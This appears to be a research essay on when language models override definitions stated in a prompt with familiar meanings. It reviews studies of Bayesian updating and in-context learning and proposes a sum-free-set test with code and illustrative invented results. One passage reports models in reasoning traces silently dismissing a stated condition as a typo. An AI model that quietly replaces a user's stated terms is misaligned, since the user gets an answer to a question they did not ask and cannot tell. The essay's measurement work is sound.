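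In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian inference, but argue that the departure from it is small. They gave Qwen2.5 models sequences of 256 zeros and ones and compared their predictions with the ideal ones. The 7-billion-parameter model fell short of ideal by 0.020 bits per prediction and the 14-billion-parameter model by 0.011, which is very close given that a fair coin flip carries one bit. But a string of zeros and ones has no well-known continuation, so the result is only weak evidence of how models handle prompts that contradict a strong prior.

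Coin flips are a more informative test because models have expectations about them. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that all their models favored heads before seeing any flips. When a prompt gave the percentage of flips that land on heads, base models largely ignored it and kept giving heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80%. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better. Listing actual flips worked better than stating the percentage. Three flips improved the predictions considerably, but even 100 didn't fully correct them.

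Gupta, Corona and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to poor priors rather than faulty updating. In the worked example, too, the reader updates correctly but starts from a prior that is too far off. However, the models also gave older flips less weight than recent ones, which ordinary Bayesian updating would not do in this setting.

Models can also give evidence too much weight. In *BayesBench* (2026), models predicted the next coin flip after each of 100 flips. After h heads in t flips, an ideal player with no initial preference gives heads a probability of (1 + h)/(2 + t). Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%. Similarly, in the number game, the Bayesian model that best fitted o1-mini was the one without a prior. Language models therefore do not always rely on a strong prior.

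Much of this evidence comes from models that predict without writing out any working. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared models with reasoning on and off. Their prompts described eight invented classes of protein and gave the prior probability of each class and the likelihood of each laboratory result. The models had to update the probabilities after up to six experiments. Their answers were far off without reasoning but very close to exact with it, and the remaining errors were slips in arithmetic.

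A current reasoning model can therefore do the 1000-to-1 calculation if the prompt supplies the numbers. In a question about sum-free sets, the model first has to notice that there are two readings, then estimate for itself how probable each one is. Filbry and colleagues show that models can apply Bayes' rule on request, but this doesn't establish that they weigh a familiar definition correctly without being asked.

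### When keeping the usual meaning is reasonable

People make typing errors, and a good assistant often answers the question they meant to ask. Suppose someone writes that a prime is a number with exactly three divisors and asks how many primes there are below 20. The answer is 2 under that definition, because only 4 and 9 qualify, but 8 under the usual definition of exactly two divisors. "Three" is probably a slip, so this person probably wants 8.

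In the reversed sum-free question, by contrast, the definition refers to two different elements, and the label for {2, 4, 5} agrees with it. If the author meant the standard definition, the prompt contains two mistakes that happen to match. If each mistake has a 5% chance and they are independent, together they lower the odds in favor of the standard definition from 1000 to 1 to 2.5 to 1.

Even 1000 to 1, which might describe how people use "sum-free" in general, is too high a starting point for prompts that spell out a definition. People who spell out an unusual definition usually mean it, and someone who wanted the standard one would have had little reason to add the word "different". So a model's prior for the standard meaning should be much weaker for such a prompt than that meaning's frequency in the training data would suggest.

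A model can also give both answers. Even if the odds are 2.5 to 1 for the standard reading, a model that answers only 10 will give the wrong answer to about 29% of the people who send this prompt. If it answers 11 and adds a sentence saying that the usual definition would give 10, everyone gets the answer they need.

Silently replacing a stated definition is a fault even when the guess behind it is sensible, because the user can't tell that the model guessed. In some reasoning traces on altered puzzles, models dismissed a condition as a typing error, which might have been helpful if the final answer had mentioned it. When there is no room for a comment, for instance because a program reads only a number, following the stated definition is usually safer, since the user can at least check the result against the prompt.

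If a prompt's definition and labels contradict each other, however, a model makes no mistake by using the standard meaning and pointing out the contradiction.

### Small models with a known prior

Researchers usually can't check whether a model gives its prior the right weight, because they don't know how strong the prior is. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* by training small language models from scratch on text the team had generated.

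The text records simple puzzle games. A player stands in a room whose exit is blocked by obstacles, such as a locked chest, with two possible tools for each one. In the normal case the familiar tool, here a key, works 80% of the time and the other tool, a hammer, never works. In the changed case the key never works and the hammer does. Each failure produces the same message, "nothing", so a player can't tell bad luck from a changed lock. If a lock has changed with probability v, then after k failures of the key the probability that it has changed is

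π(k) = v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2ᵏ).

With v = 0.05, the odds that the lock is normal start at 19 to 1. Each failure multiplies them by 0.2, just as each counterexample multiplied the odds by 0.05 in the misprint example. The probability π that the lock has been changed rises from 5% to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. On the last possible try, the key succeeds with probability 0.8 × (1 − π) and the hammer with probability π, so the hammer is the better choice once π exceeds 0.44. The ideal player tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

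Each model trained on 9 million games, seeing each game once. In these games, a scripted player switched to the hammer with probability π(k). Most of the models had 10.7 million parameters. After training, the researchers measured how each model divided its probability between the two tools. They then applied reinforcement learning, rewarding the models for leaving the room in time. The table shows the percentage of probability on the hammer.

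| Situation | Ideal belief | Before reinforcement learning | After | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of locks change, one failure | 21 | 22 | 10 | key |
| 5% of locks change, two failures | 57 | 56 | 77 | hammer |
| 30% of locks change, one failure | 68 | 67 | 84 | hammer |

Before reinforcement learning, the models were on average less than two percentage points from the ideal belief, at least for rules they had seen often. This doesn't show that they calculate with Bayes' rule, because the player in their training data switched at exactly these rates, and a model that had only learned the player's habits would match them too.

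Rules that appeared in only 900 games produced flatter curves, which changed less with each failure. Surprisingly, more frequent rules were easier to dislodge, because the models had also been exposed to more of their failures.

### When reinforcement learning helps the prior

Where switching was already common, reinforcement learning made the models better at choosing when to switch, even though the key usually earns the reward. They used the hammer less when the key was the better choice and more when the hammer was. This closed 74 to 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible player.

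The researchers then made switching rare. In most of the new training games, a different player kept trying the key until it had failed four times, which was too late to matter. The model learned to switch in 21 of 30 reinforcement learning runs when the training data showed the hammer in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, but in none of 90 runs when the share was 1 in 232 or lower. Those 90 runs also reduced the small probability that the models had given the hammer by between a quarter and a half, which sharpened the prior.

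This happens because the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and training favors those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is favored. The model can therefore learn to use the hammer from a group only if at least one attempt uses it and succeeds. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated the expected number of such groups before each run. Runs with an expected number of about 35 had an even chance of succeeding, and those with about 80 had a 90% chance.

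The count also correctly predicted that more training would help. With four to eight times as much, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the 1-in-232 level, close to the predicted 15.1. Most runs learned to switch for either all nine test rules or none of them. Of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some.

This suggests how later training could affect the way a model handles redefined words. If practice problems almost never redefine a term, an attempt that applies an unusual definition will almost never earn a reward. Reinforcement learning might then strengthen the model's preference for the standard meaning, while training on many problems that do redefine terms might weaken it. Nobody appears to have tested this with mathematical definitions.

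These results may not hold for larger models. The largest model in this study had 85 million parameters, and the games used a vocabulary of 108 tokens. The evidence that the lock had changed was a series of ambiguous failures, whereas a definition stated in a prompt is explicit. The small models also couldn't reason in writing about whether the lock had changed. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues say the threshold of 35 groups applies only to their games and training method.

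The researchers took a first look at a model trained on real text, OLMo-3-7B, using four public versions from successive stages of its training. After one failure, the final version switched tools 95% of the time for rules with a weak prior and 74% of the time for rules with a strong one. Later training made the model switch more often after a failure. But part of the difference between the two kinds of rules was present before any failure, and the model couldn't play whole games well enough for the researchers to try reinforcement learning on it.

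### Getting past the prior

In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that gives a familiar answer could have given the right one. They gave Llama 3 8B three simple tasks: counting identical letters, decoding a cipher that shifts each letter, and forming a word from the initials of other words. The model tended to give common answers, such as multiples of ten when counting. In one cipher it correctly decoded the letters i, n, f, i, d, e and l, one per line, but then gave the answer as "infield" instead of "infidel".

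The table gives accuracy in percent. For the second row, the researchers only added an instruction telling the model not to rely on its prior knowledge.

| Version of the model | Counting | Cipher | Initials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.5 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| With the added instruction | 49.2 | 34.5 | 46.3 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 37.5 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| Best single layer fine-tuned | 72.3 | 99.4 | 99.9 |

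The instruction contains no information about the right answer, so the model must already have been able to solve many of the problems it got wrong. But the instruction helped little with the cipher, and it may have worked partly by making the model more careful in general.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude, from indirect evidence, that the model's internal representations contained the information needed for the correct answers. They first trained a probe, a small network that predicts the answer from the model's internal activity, but it failed on answers missing from its training data. Two methods of adjusting the activity directly brought no significant improvement either. Light fine-tuning did work, and they tested it only on answers that had not appeared during the fine-tuning. Success on these new answers suggests that the model already had the information. But fine-tuning can also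 teach a skill, and it gave smaller gains on two comparison tasks where the prior should matter little.

None of these tasks redefines a word. The prior here is a tendency to produce common outputs. This is related to the tendency to use a familiar definition, but the two may work differently.

### How examples change an answer inside a model

Language models process text in a series of layers, and researchers can read off a provisional answer partway through. In an early study that did this, *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models, all now old, demonstrations with either correct or consistently wrong labels. In the early layers, the provisional answers were about equally accurate in both cases. At a certain depth, around layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J, accuracy began to fall when the labels were wrong.

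A small number of attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, partly caused this. Some heads in the later layers picked up the wrong labels from similar examples and made those labels more likely. Disabling five of these heads in GPT-J closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct demonstrations and prompts with wrong ones across 14 datasets.

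Halawi and colleagues treat following the wrong labels as a failure, while a flipped-label test counts it as a success. What matters here is that the models seem to have favored the ordinary answer first and changed it later, under the influence of the examples. If so, a model would give the ordinary answer whenever that influence was too weak to change it.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) describes the later step in more detail, using false sums. Ye, Jia and Ren gave models examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, then asked for 3 + 3. The prior favors 6, but the examples imply 7. All six models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, learned the false rule to some extent and improved with more examples. Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 answered almost perfectly with eight examples. Examples alone can therefore lead even small models to answer against some of the most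 familiar facts in their training data.

Ye and colleagues traced how Gemma 2 9B follows examples in which every sum is one too high. As it reads "1 + 1 =", the model appears to compute the ordinary sum, 2. When the next token is 3, certain attention heads detect the mismatch. Other heads carry it forward to the new question and add 1 to the result. With 16 examples, the model followed the false rule 86% of the time. When the researchers disabled six of these heads, it gave the ordinary sum every time. Disabling six random heads made little difference.

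The method broke down when the rule was more complicated. The researchers gave Gemma 2 9B 32 examples of addition in base 8, without naming the base. In base 8, the ordinary sum is sometimes still right, as in 60 + 16 = 76. In other cases, one digit has to change (25 + 16 is 43, not 41) or both do (13 + 35 is 50, not 48). The model gave the ordinary sum in 83 of 100 cases where one digit had to change and in 68 of 100 where both did.

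These answers match the prior, probably because the model couldn't work out when to make the adjustment. It is unlikely to have discounted the examples, since it followed examples like 1 + 1 = 3. The result also qualifies the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues, because off-by-one addition is probably very rare in training data, yet models learned it, apparently by combining two things they could already do. A new definition may be easy to learn if it is a simple adjustment to the old one, but hard if the adjustment depends on conditions.

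The looser definition of "sum-free" differs from the stricter one only in that it ignores sums of an element with itself. In the contest problem, this changes the argument only when the largest element is even.

### Telling the causes apart

A model could give the prior answer for at least four reasons. The standard meaning may be very frequent in the pretraining data. Later training may have rewarded answers that use it. The model may treat the unusual definition or example as a mistake, or it may fail to work out what the example implies. More than one of these can be true, and testing each one requires a different experiment.

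| Possible cause | Experiment that would help to isolate it |
|---|---|
| Frequency in pretraining | Train otherwise identical models from scratch on text with more or fewer standard uses of the term |
| Later training | Compare versions of one model from successive stages, or repeat the later training with redefined terms included |
| Distrust of the prompt | State that someone has checked the definition and labels |
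| Weak use of examples | Replace the familiar term with an invented word and keep the examples |

Telling Qwen3-32B that the question contained no typing errors helped it on altered problems, but such a hint may also make a model read more carefully. An experimenter could control for this by comparing the hint "the label on {2, 4, 5} is correct" with "look closely at {2, 4, 5}". If only the first one helps, distrust of the prompt is the better explanation.

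Another measurement is how much each discriminating example lowers the natural logarithm of the odds. By Bayes' rule, the drop should be the same for each example. In the worked case, the logarithm starts at 6.9 and falls by about 3 with each example. A strong prior raises the starting value but doesn't change the size of the drop. Distrust of the examples and weak use of them both make the drop smaller, but only weak use should also make it smaller for an invented word.

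An experimenter could estimate the odds by asking the same question many times with zero, one, two or more discriminating examples, and dividing the number of answers that follow the prior by the number that follow the prompt. Each added example may not shift the odds equally, because models weigh recent coin flips more heavily than old ones. The experimenter should therefore vary the order of the examples between trials.

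Pretraining is the hardest cause to isolate. The developers of most deployed models don't publish the training text, and users can use only the final version, after all the later training. Comparing a common term with a rare one doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because common terms also tend to be simpler and to appear more often in practice problems. The test with an invented word can show that the familiar term is causing an error, but not whether the error comes from pretraining or later training.

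## How to measure the effect in set and number questions

Anyone with access to a language model can test for override in set questions, because a short program can find the right answer under each definition. The test proposed here gives a model the same question with different definitions and examples. A prior answer counts as override only if the model has shown, in a separate question, that it can apply the prompt's definition. Nobody appears to have run this exact test, so the illustrative results are invented.

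### Choosing the questions

Each item needs a property with two definitions that lead to different answers. For the largest sum-free subset of {1, ..., n}, n has to be even, because the two definitions give the same answer when n is odd. The choice of n also matters for Sidon sets, whose pairwise sums are all different. The largest Sidon set in {1, ..., 7} has four elements under both definitions. In {1, ..., 8}, the largest still has four if the sums include each number added to itself, but five ({1, 2, 3, 5, 8}) if they don't.

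It also helps if the two answers are far apart. A model that applies the altered definition and then makes an off-by-one slip may answer 10 instead of 11, which looks exactly like override. Other starting sets give wider gaps. The largest sum-free subset of {1, 2, 4, ..., 512} has five elements under the standard definition, because it can't contain both a number and its double. Under the looser definition, all ten numbers qualify. Random starting sets can supply an almost unlimited number of new questions, as long as the experimenter keeps only those for which the two answers differ.

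This Python program finds both answers by checking every subset:

```python
from itertools import combinations, combinations_with_replacement

def sum_free(s, doubles):
    pairs = combinations_with_replacement(s, 2) if doubles else combinations(s, 2)
    return not any(x + y in s for x, y in pairs)

def largest(n, doubles):
    best = 0
    for mask in range(2**n):
        s = {i + 1 for i in range(n) if mask >> i & 1}
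        if len(s) > best and sum_free(s, doubles):
            best = len(s)
    return best

print(largest(20, True), largest(20, False))   # 10 11
```

For n = 20 there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, which an ordinary laptop can check in well under a minute. Each extra number doubles the count, so n = 30 would need a faster method.

The measurement needs more than one property, since a model might handle "sum-free" unusually well or badly. Other suitable words with two definitions include "divisor" (with or without the number itself), "between" (with or without the endpoints) and "prime" (with or without 1).

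### One item in all its versions

The task in every version but the last is to find the size of the largest sum-free subset of {1, 2, ..., 20} and give it as a whole number on the final line.

| Version | Definition in the prompt | Example in the prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | none | none | 10 |
| Standard | x + y is never in the set for any elements x and y, which may be the same | {1, 2, 3} is not sum-free | 10 |
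| Standard, with discriminating example | same as above | {2, 4, 5} is not sum-free | 10 |
| Altered | x + y is never in the set for any two different elements x and y | {1, 4, 6} is sum-free | 11 |
| Altered, with discriminating example | same as above | {2, 4, 5} is sum-free | 11 |
| Example only, altered label | no two elements add up to an element of the set | {2, 4, 5} is sum-free | 11 |
| Example only, standard label | same as above | {2, 4, 5} is not sum-free | 10 |
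| Invented name | the altered definition, for a "dorvic" set | {1, 4, 6} is dorvic | 11 |
| Classification | the altered definition | none | see below |

The bare question shows which answer the model gives by default. We expect 10 for "sum-free", but for a word like "coprime" we may not know the default answer until the model gives it.

The two standard and two altered versions present each definition with and without the discriminating example. {1, 2, 3} and {1, 4, 6} have the same label under both definitions, so they don't help the model distinguish them. They are included because adding any example might raise accuracy. The standard versions serve a similar purpose. If {2, 4, 5} raises accuracy just as much with the standard definition, it probably makes the model more careful in general. This comparison is weak if the model already gets nearly every standard version right, because its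 score then has little room to rise.

In the example-only versions, only the label on {2, 4, 5} shows whether an element can be added to itself. The prompts still need some definition, because {2, 4, 5} alone would fit many other rules. The two prompts differ only in the word "not", so a model that gives the same answer to both has not used the example.

The version with the invented name "dorvic set" tests whether the word "sum-free" itself causes errors. This control is imperfect because a model may still recognise the definition as a variant of a famous one.

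### Checking that the model understands the definition

The classification question gives the altered definition and asks which of {2, 4, 5}, {3, 6, 7}, {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 5} are sum-free. The correct answers are {2, 4, 5} and {3, 6, 7}, which both fail under the standard definition because 2 + 2 = 4 and 3 + 3 = 6. The other two sets fail under either definition. A model that uses the standard definition will reject all four sets, and one that tends to say yes will accept too many. A model that guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right.

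This question belongs in a separate conversation because it could draw the model's attention to the unusual condition. The prompt must also leave out the label on {2, 4, 5} because the model could copy it.

A model that passes may still be unable to solve the full problem. But if it answers 11 for dorvic sets and 10 for sum-free sets when the prompt defines both the same way, inability probably doesn't explain the 10.

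### The two measures

An item is eligible if the model gives the prior answer to the bare question and classifies all four sets correctly. The override rate is then

override rate = (eligible items on which the model gives the prior answer to the altered version) / (all eligible items).

The example effect is the share of prompt answers to the altered version with the discriminating example, minus the share without it. The experimenter should calculate this effect over all items, because an example may also help a model that had misunderstood the definition.

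Suppose two models each have 200 eligible items and answer the altered version as follows.

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt answer | 170 | 48 |
| Prior answer | 12 | 12 |
| Any other answer | 18 | 140 |

Both models have an override rate of 6%. Most of model B's answers fit neither definition, which suggests that it can't do the mathematics. If we counted every wrong answer as override, the rates would be 15% and 76%, and model B would wrongly seem far more likely to use the standard meaning.

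A few of the 12 prior answers may also be slips. When the prompt answer is 11, we can compare how often the model answers 10 and how often it answers 12, since an off-by-one slip could produce either. We can also estimate the number of slips by using the invented name. If model A still gives the prior answer on 3 of the same 200 items when the property is called "dorvic", the familiar word accounts for roughly 9 of the 12.

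A reply such as "11, although the usual definition would give 10" counts as a prompt answer. Refusals go with the other answers.

Items whose definition and example contradict each other have no right answer, so they should be excluded from both measures. They can easily arise by accident if the program that generates the prompts changes the definition but keeps the old label on {2, 4, 5}.

An experimenter could include such prompts deliberately, to see whether a model points out the contradiction. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, ran a similar test with documents that contradicted facts the models knew. Only about a third of the responses in their multiple-choice tests mentioned the conflict. Gemini and two open models mentioned it considerably more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. An experimenter who scored only the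 final number would miss that difference.

### How earlier studies measured similar conflicts

The override rate is a variation on an older idea. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, used questions that come with a passage containing the answer, and replaced the answer in the passage. In one example, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, then calculated a "memorization ratio":

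original answers / (original answers + substitute answers).

For questions that appeared in training, or whose answers did, this ratio rose from below 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. These were early models fine-tuned for question answering, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

The memorization ratio counts only prior answers and answers that follow the prompt, so it would be 6.6% for model A and 20% for model B, although both gave the prior answer on 12 of 200 items. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) also points out that a low ratio is hard to interpret if the model may never have known the prior answer. Asking the bare question shows whether it did.

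Numbers are also easier to score. Longpre and colleagues required an exact match, so they classified "the astros" as "other" rather than as the original answer, "the Houston Astros".

The "evidence bypass" rate in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is more similar to the override rate. It is the share of originally correct answers that a model keeps after the document is changed to support a different answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate a larger one on questions about research papers. Its accuracy on the original papers rose from 49.0% to 52.4%, but its bypass rate rose from 20.1% to 35.8%. A model can therefore get better at ordinary questions while relying less on the information in the prompt.

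Xu and colleagues warn that each model's rate covers only the questions that model got right, so two models' rates are based on different sets of questions. The override rate has the same problem. Comparing models only on items that are eligible for all of them is one remedy. Luo and colleagues used only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, which left 86 of 142 questions. This makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves fewer and probably easier questions.

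Override should also depend on how much probability the model gives its prior answer. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) gave six models documents with correct or altered facts, such as drug doses and Olympic records. The more probability a model had given its own answer beforehand, the less often it adopted the document's. Each 10-point increase in that probability was associated with a drop of 1 to 4.5 points in the adoption rate, depending on the subject. For set questions, an experimenter could ask each bare question 20 times and check whether override is more common when all 20 answers are 10 than when only 12 are.

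*ClashEval* also shows why answers that match neither the document nor the model's own answer need a separate category. When the document was right and Llama 3's own answer was wrong, the model kept its own answer 4.1% of the time and gave a third answer 16.6% of the time. Counting both as attachment to the prior would have made the effect look about five times as large.

A model may be right to ignore a document, since the document can be false. That reason doesn't apply to a definition, which sets what the prompt's own words mean. The difference matters when interpreting *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026), which mainly measures how often models adopt a false claim from a news-style passage, so that following the prompt is an error.

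Their method still carries over well. They first ask each question without a passage, which separates what a model knows from what it doesn't, and they score abstentions and unrelated errors separately. The instructions around a passage can also have a large effect. On events from before the models' knowledge cutoffs, OpenAI's o4-mini adopted 33.9% of the false claims when instructed to give the answer it believed, and 87.0% when instructed to check the passage but use it as the primary basis for its answer. An override rate could be just as sensitive to a sentence like "Use the definition given here", so that sentence should be in every version or in none, and a second run should reverse the choice.

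Lai and Huang use one answer to classify a question as known. Asking five times and requiring at least four prior answers would be safer, because a single answer of 10 could be luck.

### Comparing probabilities with and without the definition

A definition can influence a model without changing its answer. Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding*, give a formal criterion for cases where it has almost no influence. They divide a prompt into a task description T and data D. In a set question, T would be the definition and D the rest. D induces a "strong prior" if the model's predictions are nearly the same with and without T:

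δ(p(· | T, D), p(· | D)) ≤ ε.

Here ε is a small threshold chosen in advance, and δ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In one example, an early OpenAI model had to continue the alphabet after "P, Q, R, S, T". An instruction to skip the next letter, U, lowered the probability of U only from 99% to 98%.

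Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the sum-free question.

| Answer | With the altered definition | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Any other | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The distance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15 + 0) = 0.15. The definition has made 11 four times as likely, but 10 is still the most likely answer.

On Redefine, the distance averaged 0.12 across nine models. A small distance doesn't show that a model understood the definition and disregarded it. GPT-2 had a distance of only 0.01 and still put 62.5% of its probability on the correct answers, so it may have failed to use the definition at all. The criterion, like the override rate, therefore needs a comprehension check.

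Douglas and colleagues also use the two sets of probabilities to correct the answer. Their method, prior-aware decoding, multiplies each probability by (probability with T / probability without T)^α and rescales the results so they add up to 1. With α = 1, the weight of 11 becomes 0.20 × 4 = 0.80 and the weight of 10 becomes 0.70 × 0.82 = 0.58, so the model answers 11. With α = 2, the method improved performance in 41 of 44 combinations of model and task. On Redefine, it raised the probability that Llama 2 13B gave a correct answer from 56.8% to 83.6%.

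If the correction changes the answer from 10 to 11, the definition influenced the model, but not strongly enough. The method requires access to token probabilities, and Douglas and colleagues tested it only on old models that answer without reasoning first. For a reasoning model, an experimenter could estimate the two distributions by asking the question many times with and without the definition.

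### What 12 overrides in 200 items would show

Model A overrode the definition on 12 of 200 eligible items, or 6%. Another 200 items of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure. Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true rate in about 95% of such experiments:

(p + z²/2N ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N).

With p = 0.06, N = 200 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%. The data are therefore consistent with a model that overrides as few as one definition in 29 or as many as one in ten.

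Even if the model had overridden none of the 200, its true rate could still be above zero. A model with a true rate of 1.5% would produce no overrides in 200 independent items about 5% of the time, since 0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Zero overrides would therefore be good evidence that the rate is below about 1.5% for items like these, but not for longer problems or less familiar properties. With only 40 eligible items, the limit would be about 7%, so a report of zero overrides should always state the number of eligible items.

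The number of answers that change in each direction matters for the example effect. Suppose the test has 250 items, and adding {2, 4, 5}, or its counterpart for another property, turns 24 wrong answers into prompt answers and 9 prompt answers into wrong ones. The effect is (24 − 9)/250, or 6 percentage points. McNemar's test, which Lai and Huang also use, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if changes in both directions were equally likely. Here it is about 1.4%. If 60 answers had improved and 45 had got worse, the effect would still be 6 points, but the probability would be about 17%.

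### Related items and repeated answers

These calculations assume that the items are independent, but questions built from the same template probably aren't. If a model overlooks the word "different" when n is 20, it may well do so when n is 18. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes a standard correction. The sample is effectively smaller by a factor of

1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the average number of items per template and ρ measures how similar the results within a template are. Suppose ρ = 0.3. If the 200 items come from 50 templates, m is 4 and the factor is 1.9, so they carry as much information as about 105 independent items. The interval widens to roughly 3–12%. If they come from only 10 templates, the factor is 6.7 and the interval is roughly 2–20%. Adding a new property is therefore worth much more than adding another value of n. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups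 as the usual minimum for standard methods of this kind.

In practice, ρ is unknown, and it is easier to use a cluster bootstrap. A program draws 50 templates at random from the 50, allowing repeats, keeps all the items of each one and recalculates the override rate. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) applies this method to 15 tasks with five attempts each, and notes that intervals which treat the attempts as independent are typically about 1.5 times narrower. The gap can be larger. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, correct standard errors can be more than three times the ones researchers usually report. (A bootstrap is no use when there are no overrides at all, because every resample will then also show zero.)

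Asking each question five times can show whether a model overrides the same definitions every time. If it overrides 6% of 200 definitions, it could be overriding the same 12 each time, or it could have a 6% chance of overriding any definition. The first pattern points to particular words or problems that someone could identify and fix. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends repeated answers as a way to reduce random variation. The experimenter should average the five answers for each item before calculating the interval, because the sample is still 200 items rather than 1,000.

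Average accuracy can also hide a lack of consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter score that requires consistent success across a family. Some questions test whether a model can follow symbolic rules without regard to meaning, and others test whether it can follow instructions that go against its natural output. Both test skills close to the one that the altered definition requires, though most of the errors on the whole exam were in visual perception.

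Kelly and colleagues selected seed questions that at least one of five models got wrong in four tries, so the scores don't describe easy questions in general. Some drop is also unavoidable when several answers all have to be right. A model with a 97% chance of answering each of four independent questions correctly gets all four right only 89% of the time.

If a model overrides each definition independently 6% of the time, a user who asks four questions has a 22% chance of at least one override. If the overrides all fall in the same few families, the chance could be as low as 6%. A study should therefore report both the overall rate and the share of families with any override.

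### Training data, tools and reasoning effort

The 2025 contest question and its answer are public, so a model that answers 10 may be recalling the answer or applying the standard definition. Testing the model on random starting sets helps distinguish the two. Probably nobody has published the size of the largest sum-free subset of {3, 6, 7, 10, 14, 20, 23, 46}, which is 4 under the standard definition and 6 under the looser one. A model that answers 4 has probably worked it out with the standard definition. If override is common for {1, ..., 20} and rare for random sets, memorised answers are the likelier cause.

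A model that can run code may write a program much like the one above and get the right answer without a proof, as long as it translates the definition correctly. The code shows which definition the model used, because the program has to either include or leave out each number added to itself. Results with and without code tools should be kept separate, since the two setups test different skills.

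The experimenter should also test more than one reasoning effort setting and record which one was in use, since switching reasoning on made some models much worse at altered puzzles but not others.

Each definition should also appear in several wordings, such as "two different elements", "distinct elements" and "x ≠ y". If override almost disappears with one wording, the model may have missed a word in the others. Rewordings don't count as new items, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, each with all of its paraphrases.

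The full design has nine versions of each item. With 250 items and five answers per version, it requires 11,250 answers per model, and more if it tests several wordings or levels of effort. A sensible pilot would use only the bare question, the altered version and the classification question.

### Faulty keys

Wrong answer keys can distort results more than any of this. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) describes how physicists reviewed six widely used physics benchmarks. On three that draw on public sources, they examined 152 apparent failures by GPT-5.6-Sol and attributed 148 to faulty questions, wrong reference answers or grading errors, and four to the model. One automatic grader gave no credit for a tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

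After corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam and from 61.0% to 87.2% on a test of condensed matter theory. The two Humanity's Last Exam scores aren't directly comparable, because they cover different questions. The experts reviewed only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and they removed the flawed ones. Any faulty question on which the model happened to match the answer key would have stayed in. The audit still shows convincingly that most of the apparent failures it examined weren't the model's fault.

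A faulty answer key could make a test show override where there is none. If the prompt allows x and y to be equal but the program that computes the key requires them to differ, every correct answer of 10 will count as an override. Exhaustive search doesn't prevent this, because it solves the problem as coded, which may differ from the one in the prompt.

Two people should therefore write the programs independently, working only from the text of the prompts, and compare their answers. Where a formula exists, such as n/2 and n/2 + 1 for even n, it provides another check. Someone should also read a sample of both the items that models got right and those they got wrong, because checking only the failures would correct the errors that lowered a model's score but leave those that raised it.
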